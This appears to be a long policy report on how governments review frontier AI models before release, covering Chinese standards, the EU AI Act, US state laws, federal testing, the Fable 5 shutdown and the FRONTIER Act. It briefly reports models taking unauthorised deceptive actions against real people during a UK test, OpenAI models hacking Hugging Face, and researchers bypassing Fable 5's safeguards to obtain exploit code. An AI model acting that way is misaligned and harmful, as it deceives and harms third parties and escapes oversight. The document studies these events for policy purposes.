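| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 per cent acceptable |

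A model that refused every question about Chinese history or politics would pass one of the two refusal tests and fail the other. A provider therefore cannot comply by blocking those subjects entirely.

This standard has published numerical pass marks, which no Western government has for general-purpose models. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. A regulator may tolerate that for rude or politically unwelcome answers, which providers can also filter, but the same pass rate would be useless for biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough to cause harm. Seventeen of the 31 risks concern discrimination and political or other prohibited content, and none of the pass rates measures whether a model can hack a computer network or help a novice in a laboratory. A separate Chinese policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September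 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is not binding.

China's filing requirement also depends on who will use the model rather than on how capable it is. A company must file for a weak chatbot offered to the public but not for a far stronger model used only by its own researchers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it, but may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. A developer that plans its training carefully will therefore often notify the Commission months before release.

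Otherwise, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke failures, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out these general duties in more detail. A company that signs it sets criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept, and may release a model only if it judges that the risks meet them. It must normally involve independent evaluators. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or an interim report by then and the full one within 15 working days. Signing is optional, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined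 to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and notifying the Commission does not start a waiting period. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignored the code's report would risk a large fine but could still put its model on sale.

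The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come closer to certification. These systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval.

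The Act's requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A conformity assessment covers a system intended for a particular purpose. If a supplier used Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool would need an assessment, but Heron itself would not, even if it could help someone make a virus.

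### Three state laws that require publication

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

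A developer's main duty at release is to publish a transparency report on its website. In New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the developer must do this by the time it deploys a new frontier model, or an existing one that it has changed substantially. Officials may therefore not see the report until the day the model is available to customers.

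Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes what developers must disclose under the Illinois law. Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the model's system card.

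Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California requires them to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which gives officials some information about models that have not been released.

None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. A developer could release a model that had done alarmingly well in a test of biological knowledge, as long as it reported the result honestly and its own framework permitted release. It would break the law if it hid the result or departed from its framework.

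The legislators chose this approach deliberately. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it, which she signed in March 2026. Even under these stricter versions, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued later if it disagreed.

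Supporters of the current laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for later policy. This approach is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it protects the public from a dangerous release only if publicity or the fear of a lawsuit changes the developer's mind.

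Because the laws rely on a compute threshold, California's reporting duty would not have applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Illinois requires the most of developers. From January 2027, a large developer must meet disclosure and registration requirements to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Registration identifies the developer but does not involve a finding that the model is safe. From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to examine its internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit.

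These conditions address part of Khan's criticism of audits, described earlier, because the law requires the auditor to be independent. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and complies largely by following a framework it wrote itself. An annual audit may also come months after a model is released.

New York has put a new office within the state's financial regulator in charge of its law. The office can adopt further rules to implement it, so the required disclosures may become more detailed. Turning them into an approval system would probably need new legislation.

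### Government testing by agreement

The British and US governments have specialist teams that test frontier models, but developers do not have to submit their models for testing. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, within a government department in 2023. It did not pass a law giving the institute a right to see models or stop their release, so the institute's access depends on agreements with the companies.

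The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Desmarais's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (2026) reported that CAISI examines models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The early agreements did not require the government to publish its findings and left out some frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

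Such testing can still change a release, because a company may fix problems the testers find. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the British institute and private testers all tried to break its safeguards. Anthropic said this testing, including its own, took thousands of hours in total.

Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the British institute gave two models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. They took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In response, the institute built stricter network controls and began monitoring the models in real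 time. A law that made testing compulsory would also need to set rules for the testers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. This is the kind of capability-based review trigger discussed in the previous sections, but it carries no legal duty. Because the benchmarks measure only hacking, a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

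The other was a voluntary framework through which developers can show such models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this limited early access, public release may not follow immediately. Thirty days would be enough for automated tests but not for something like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

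The order sets no standard for passing the review. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

However, one of the order's general provisions preserves the authority that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority within ten days.

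### Why two models disappeared in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

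The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a complete shutdown. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic and the government appear to have judged the danger very differently. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not compare its case with Anthropic's.

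Lutnick used what exporters call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It does not publish them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that the letter cited:

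- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful that these powers extend so far. A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 sends questions to Anthropic's computers and receives answers, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The law firm Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in certain countries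 to restrict every foreign person, but it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, and the company restored that model to a group of US organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the June letter, ending the controls after 18 days. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In that wording, he conceded nothing about the department's legal authority. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

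Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, and reported that it blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government wider early access to future models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security.

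Both models were already in use, so this was a recall. But it shows that a US official can in practice make a model unavailable without an AI safety law, a published standard or a prior court finding.

### The unpublished framework and the Accord

In August, the agencies finished the framework that the June order required. Leading developers discussed it at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it. The government had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not.

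Nolan reconstructed some of its contents from people familiar with it and other press reports. It covers models that have non-public weights, have state-of-the-art abilities, and present national security risks, but one of these people told her that the last two conditions were not clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. The government would keep the model in a high-security setting during the review, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. That would restrict internal deployment, which most laws on release do not cover.

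The framework does not seem to cover models with public weights, whose release is the hardest to reverse. Some smaller developers worried instead that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The FAA also writes and applies its own standards, but it publishes them, so manufacturers and outside engineers can point out mistakes. Secrecy has an advantage, because a developer cannot train a model to score just below a threshold it does not know. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes that government-funded research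 centres assess the models and federal agencies make the final decision.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls for:

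- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that future laws might make the measures compulsory. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

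The Accord's controls apply during training, so it covers more than a test just before launch would. But it gives nobody outside the company the power to delay a model, and an auditor who finds a serious fault reports to the company's own board.

### Whether the federal review is voluntary

A developer can legally decline the federal review, but it does so knowing that the Commerce Department once took a rival's models off the market and may do so again. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

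The clearest support for this view came on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, when another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer limited the release at the government's request and described the step as temporary. Such compliance affects customers in much the same way as a conditional permit.

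But participation in government testing is weak evidence of pressure on its own, because companies had reasons to cooperate before June. Testers with security clearances may know of threats that a company does not, and a clean result reassures customers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, and three more joined a month before the shutdown.

The threat of a shutdown gives a company a reason to take part in the review only if taking part makes a shutdown less likely. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, and the review delays its release by five days because most of it runs alongside the company's own tests. The delay would cost $100 million in lost sales, and an 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million. The company would benefit financially from taking part if doing so reduced the chance of a shutdown by at least 28 percentage points. If the review delayed release by the full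 30 days, it would cost $600 million, more than the shutdown itself. The company would then have no financial reason to take part, unless it feared a longer ban or lasting damage to its relations with the government.

Anthropic's experience makes the benefit uncertain. The company gave the government access to Fable 5 before release, but the government still restricted the model three days later. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute about military uses of its models. Some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser argues that the lack of a trusted process was a problem whatever the motive, because officials had no standard way to check one company's claim about another's product.

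The review is therefore voluntary in law but probably less so in practice, at least for large American developers with many foreign customers. The pressure is weaker on companies that publish their model weights, because the framework appears not to cover such companies and a later order could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The pressure would also weaken if a court ruled that remote access to a model is not an export.

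Developers can find this arrangement harder to plan for than an openly compulsory one. An aircraft manufacturer agrees on the requirements and tests with the FAA before collecting evidence. A company that submits a model under the federal framework does not know exactly what result would satisfy the government, and completing the review does not give it a certificate that protects the model from a later letter.

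## Proposals for mandatory review with power to block a release

In 2026, politicians, companies and campaigners proposed several US laws that would make review compulsory, let an authority stop a model, or both. By early December, Congress had passed none of them.

### What a veto does to a developer's incentives

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether approval regulation would suit AI. The theory of such regulation is based largely on drugs. A company may not want to learn everything about its product, because a bad result can reduce sales and help people who sue it. If it cannot sell the product without evidence, it has a strong reason to produce some.

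Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $2 billion, and a proper trial of how much the model helps people make biological weapons costs $5 million. If the developer can release the model without approval, it can skip the trial, saving $5 million and avoiding the risk of an awkward result. If it needs approval, spending $5 million is worthwhile for a reasonable chance at $2 billion. The veto also discourages applications that are very unlikely to succeed. A developer that privately puts its chance of approval at 0.2 per cent expects the trial to bring in only $4 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it will not apply.

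Mandatory review works only if the regulator specifies the experiments in advance, since a company could otherwise run several and submit only the most favorable results. The threat of refusal must also be believable, because a company that expects approval regardless of the results will run the cheapest trial it can.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, and several companies may share the work of training a model, tuning it and connecting it to tools. Nobody can attach credible probabilities to the harms. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, but a model that helps someone release a virus harms people who never used it. This strengthens the case for a veto, because the victims had no say. It also makes a trial less informative, because watching users does not reveal the harm to others. Carpenter and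 Ezell conclude that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could ease some of these problems.

### Amodei's two plans

The best-known plan comes from Amodei, who heads a company that it would regulate. His June essay, which takes the FAA as its model, proposed compulsory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run them, an approach known as regulatory markets. The government could block a model only for risks in those four areas, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. The essay does not specify who would pay the testers or how a developer could appeal.

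Amodei's proposal is also ambiguous about the burden of proof. In one place, he wants the government to block a release if the model does not meet high safety standards, as the FAA would with an aircraft. In another, the government may block a model after determining that it presents unacceptable risks. An inconclusive test would keep the model off the market under the first wording but not under the second.

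The November outline goes further. Amodei based it on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed private testers would examine models, with power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors do.
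- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models. During the wait, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make later models more capable.

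A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days adds:

w × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 20 days and a 90-day wait by 30. Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about five. If the new model tripled the speed, the 60-day wait would delay the successor by 40 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its research most, as intended. It also gives testers time, though 60 days would barely fit the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

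### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations from later training, and places heavier duties on larger developers.

Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private body with a federal licence.

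The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must also consider risks from internal use. It reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, but the bill does not require developers to wait for a report before releasing a new model.

The Secretary of Commerce has the power to stop a model, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without proper supervision, or escaping control. A verifier that discovers an imminent risk of this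 kind must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and it lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The government carries the burden of proof. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days after the hearing decision to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

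The bill has progressed slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action by 9 September beyond referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

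### Other plans from Washington and the industry

Senators have discussed putting more of the burden on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a draft that would let the commerce secretary request proof that a company is meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework of six principles for AI legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

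Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the FRONTIER Act and California's 2025 law all use the same casualty and damage figures. In California's law, these figures determine which risks a developer must report on, while in the two federal texts they limit when the government may intervene.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, bases its proposals on how nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens are regulated. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would check the safeguards while developers build the models. The paper calls for independent tests before the military uses AI in high-risk missions, but it does not propose a general power to block commercial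 releases.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants a debate on whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. This body could write the tests that all these plans need, but it could stop a release only if a law or a binding agreement gave it that power.

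The table compares three of the plans.

| | Amodei's June essay | FRONTIER Act | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, plus a size test for outside verification | Work on the most advanced models |
| Tester | An agency or authorised private bodies | Licensed private verifiers | Federal examiners inside the company |
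| Who pays | Not settled | The developer hires the verifier | Not settled |
| Standard for blocking | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas | Imminent catastrophic risk | No general power to block |
| Burden of proof | Ambiguous | On the government | Not applicable |
| Time limit on an order | Not settled | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Not applicable |
| Appeal | Not settled | A hearing before the Secretary, then a federal court | Not applicable |

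### One model under two schemes

Suppose a very large developer trains a model called Kestrel with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the volunteer test used earlier for Heron, Kestrel raises the share of laboratory-planning problems that novices solve by 12 percentage points. Nobody has yet tried to make a weapon with it.

Under Amodei's June plan, an authorised tester would examine Kestrel before release. Suppose the regulator treats an increase of more than 5 points in the volunteers' scores as an unacceptable risk and blocks the release. Better filters would not help, because the volunteers use Kestrel with its safeguards off, so the developer retrains the model without some of its biological data. The new version raises scores by 3 points, and the regulator lets the company release it instead of the first version.

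Suppose the verifier submitted a favourable report under the FRONTIER Act in March and the developer finishes Kestrel in May. The developer publishes the test result and releases the model on the same day. If the verifier then decides that its March finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a new report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the verifier has seven more to judge the reply. The Commerce Department might not receive the developer's response until 28 days after the verifier reached its conclusion, and Kestrel would be on sale throughout.

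The verifier can recommend retraining, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to do it. The department could write rules on corrective action. If the release violated the developer's own safety framework, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. To take Kestrel off the market, the Secretary would need to show that the danger was present or impending. Twelve extra points on a planning test are a reason for concern but hardly prove that, so Kestrel would probably stay on sale.

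The FRONTIER Act would work better for recalling a model than for reviewing one before release. If investigators caught a group using Kestrel to prepare an attack, the Secretary could issue an order without waiting for a hearing. The order could cover internal use as well as sales. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, it would also apply to modified copies of Kestrel and to later models trained largely on its answers.

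Neither feature would help with Wren, the dangerous but efficiently trained model from earlier sections, because Wren falls below the bill's threshold. Even the emergency power would not apply to it. The department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it as training became more efficient.

### Capture by the companies under review

A review system can favour large companies because they can afford it more easily. A $5 million review costs 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it exempts small firms. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the act focuses on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models.

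That answers the complaint about cost. But the bill's tests require both high spending and high revenue, so they have the same gap as California's revenue test. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would have to publish a report on its model, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier.

Large companies could also gain influence over their examiners. If five developers have to hire verifiers, a verifier that works for two of them could lose half its income by offending either one. The bill tries to counter this pressure by requiring verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. The department must revoke the licence if models they verified turn out to lack adequate precautions. A verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also protects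 verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

These rules help, but the developer still chooses the verifier. The government could instead collect a fee from developers and assign verifiers itself. Using federal examiners would remove the commercial conflict of interest. But examiners who work inside one company for years may come to share its outlook, so an agency would need to rotate them.

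Companies might also influence the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and public deployment. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first request, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds within them.

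### Political favouritism

An official with the power to block releases can use it to punish a company for its politics. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to a single political appointee, who must consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but may ignore the advice. The appointee, or a hearing officer the appointee selects, also decides the developer's first appeal.

The Secretary must explain each order, describe what would end it and send a copy to Congress within three days. A developer can challenge a final order in a federal court, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. But no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under the bill could begin and end before a judge could examine the evidence.

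The Secretary can also show favouritism by doing nothing about a friendly company's model. The bill's safeguards cover orders that the Secretary issues, but give outsiders little help when the Secretary ignores a warning. Requiring permission before release would reduce this problem, because a model would stay off the market if the official did nothing. An official could still approve a friendly company's model too easily, but would have to sign a decision that others could criticise.

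Precise standards would leave less room for favouritism, but they may also miss more dangers. Amodei argues from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy that developers following a fixed list of requirements can spend 95 per cent of their compliance effort on things that matter little, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish exact tests and limits, let a technical agency revise them every few months, and apply each version equally to all developers.

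### Delay and foreign competition

Every review delays a model's benefits. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A 60-day delay would result in about 164 deaths that the model would have prevented. The review would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it had at least a 1 in 6,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. That threshold is easy to meet for a model with frightening test results. The chance may be far smaller for an ordinary model, which is a good reason to review only models that reach a trigger.

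In his June essay, Amodei calls for tighter control of frontier models but faster approval of the medicines that AI helps to discover, and he warns that regulators built for a slower pace will be overwhelmed. An AI regulator could have the same problem if developers submitted models faster than it could test them.

Foreign companies might also overtake American ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a company produces three major models a year, each making research 1.5 times as fast. A 60-day wait would then delay its progress by about 60 days a year, and a 90-day wait by about 90. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear in two to three years.

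Amodei's answer is to combine the wait with tighter export controls on chips, better protection of model weights and coordination with China. Protecting the weights matters because a thief who copied an American model could erase much of the lead in a day. But for American companies to keep their lead for long, Chinese developers would also have to slow down or face a chip shortage severe enough to hold them back. The FRONTIER Act could cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, but an American order could not recall a foreign model whose weights were already public.

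### Too few testers

All these plans need more evaluators than exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the most important requirements in the framework OpenAI proposed in June depended on evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and a supply of certified assessors that did not yet exist. It said these would take several years to create.

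Under the FRONTIER Act, the shortage of verifiers would benefit developers by delaying their duty to hire one. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the date it licensed the first verifier able to take clients. If the department took the full 180 days and licensed such a verifier immediately afterwards, developers could wait about 18 months after the law passed before hiring one. If no organisation qualified for a licence, developers would never have to hire a verifier.

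If developers needed permission to release a model, the same shortage of testers would hold up releases. Companies would have a strong reason to help train and pay for testers, but also to lobby for exemptions. Microsoft argues that governments can build on methods that companies and outside evaluators already use. A law could phase in the requirement, starting with automated tests for the few most capable models and adding longer trials as the number of testers grew.

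### A blocking standard that protects the developer

A power to block models is of little use if officials can almost never meet the conditions for using it. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply to a single incident. If criminals used a model for 100 separate cyberattacks that each caused $200 million in damage, the total would be $20 billion, but no single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act also requires the risk to be imminent, and officials may not have evidence of that until someone is about to cause the harm.

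The main argument for a high standard is that it prevents officials from shutting down a legal product on a vague suspicion. The bill's standard is also less strict than it looks, because it requires a risk of harm rather than harm that has already happened. A modest chance of a very large disaster might qualify, depending on how officials and courts interpret "material" and "imminent". The bill gives no probability for either term and defines "imminent" only as "present or impending".

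A high standard makes sense for an emergency order that interrupts a product people already rely on. It makes less sense for blocking a release, because a delay at that stage disrupts far fewer people and a mistaken release may be irreversible. A law could set a lower standard for refusing initial permission than for withdrawing it later.

How strict the standard is matters more because the FRONTIER Act would restrict state regulation. The Act targets the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, and could not require outside certification before release. The groups that signed the letter with ARI want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Amodei agrees.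 A bill introduced by California's attorney general and a state senator may test how much states can still regulate. It includes "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised shutdowns, but an official could try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, relied on powers over exports and foreign military intelligence.

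## Does the comparison with aviation hold?

In his June essay, Amodei called cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI, "at least at the current stage" of its development. But aviation's rules depend on facts about aircraft, and anyone who wants to copy them has to assume that similar facts hold for AI models. Written out in full, the argument is that a system like the FAA's would work for AI because the following premises are true of models as well as airliners:

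1. The product has a defined use.
2. Engineers know the ways in which it can fail and can list them.
3. Engineers can analyse its parts separately.
4. Service experience predicts future performance.
5. The danger begins with public use.
6. The main hazard is accident.
7. The authority can withdraw permission.
8. The maker, the regulator and the public all want the product to be safe, and accidents are visible and jointly investigated.

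A false premise does not always defeat the argument, because another method may do the same job.

### How aviation treats machine learning

Manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft, so aviation regulators have already had to find out how well their methods work for it. One possible use is a camera system that finds the runway and helps the pilot land. A neural network can learn this task from many labelled pictures, without an engineer writing the rules it follows.

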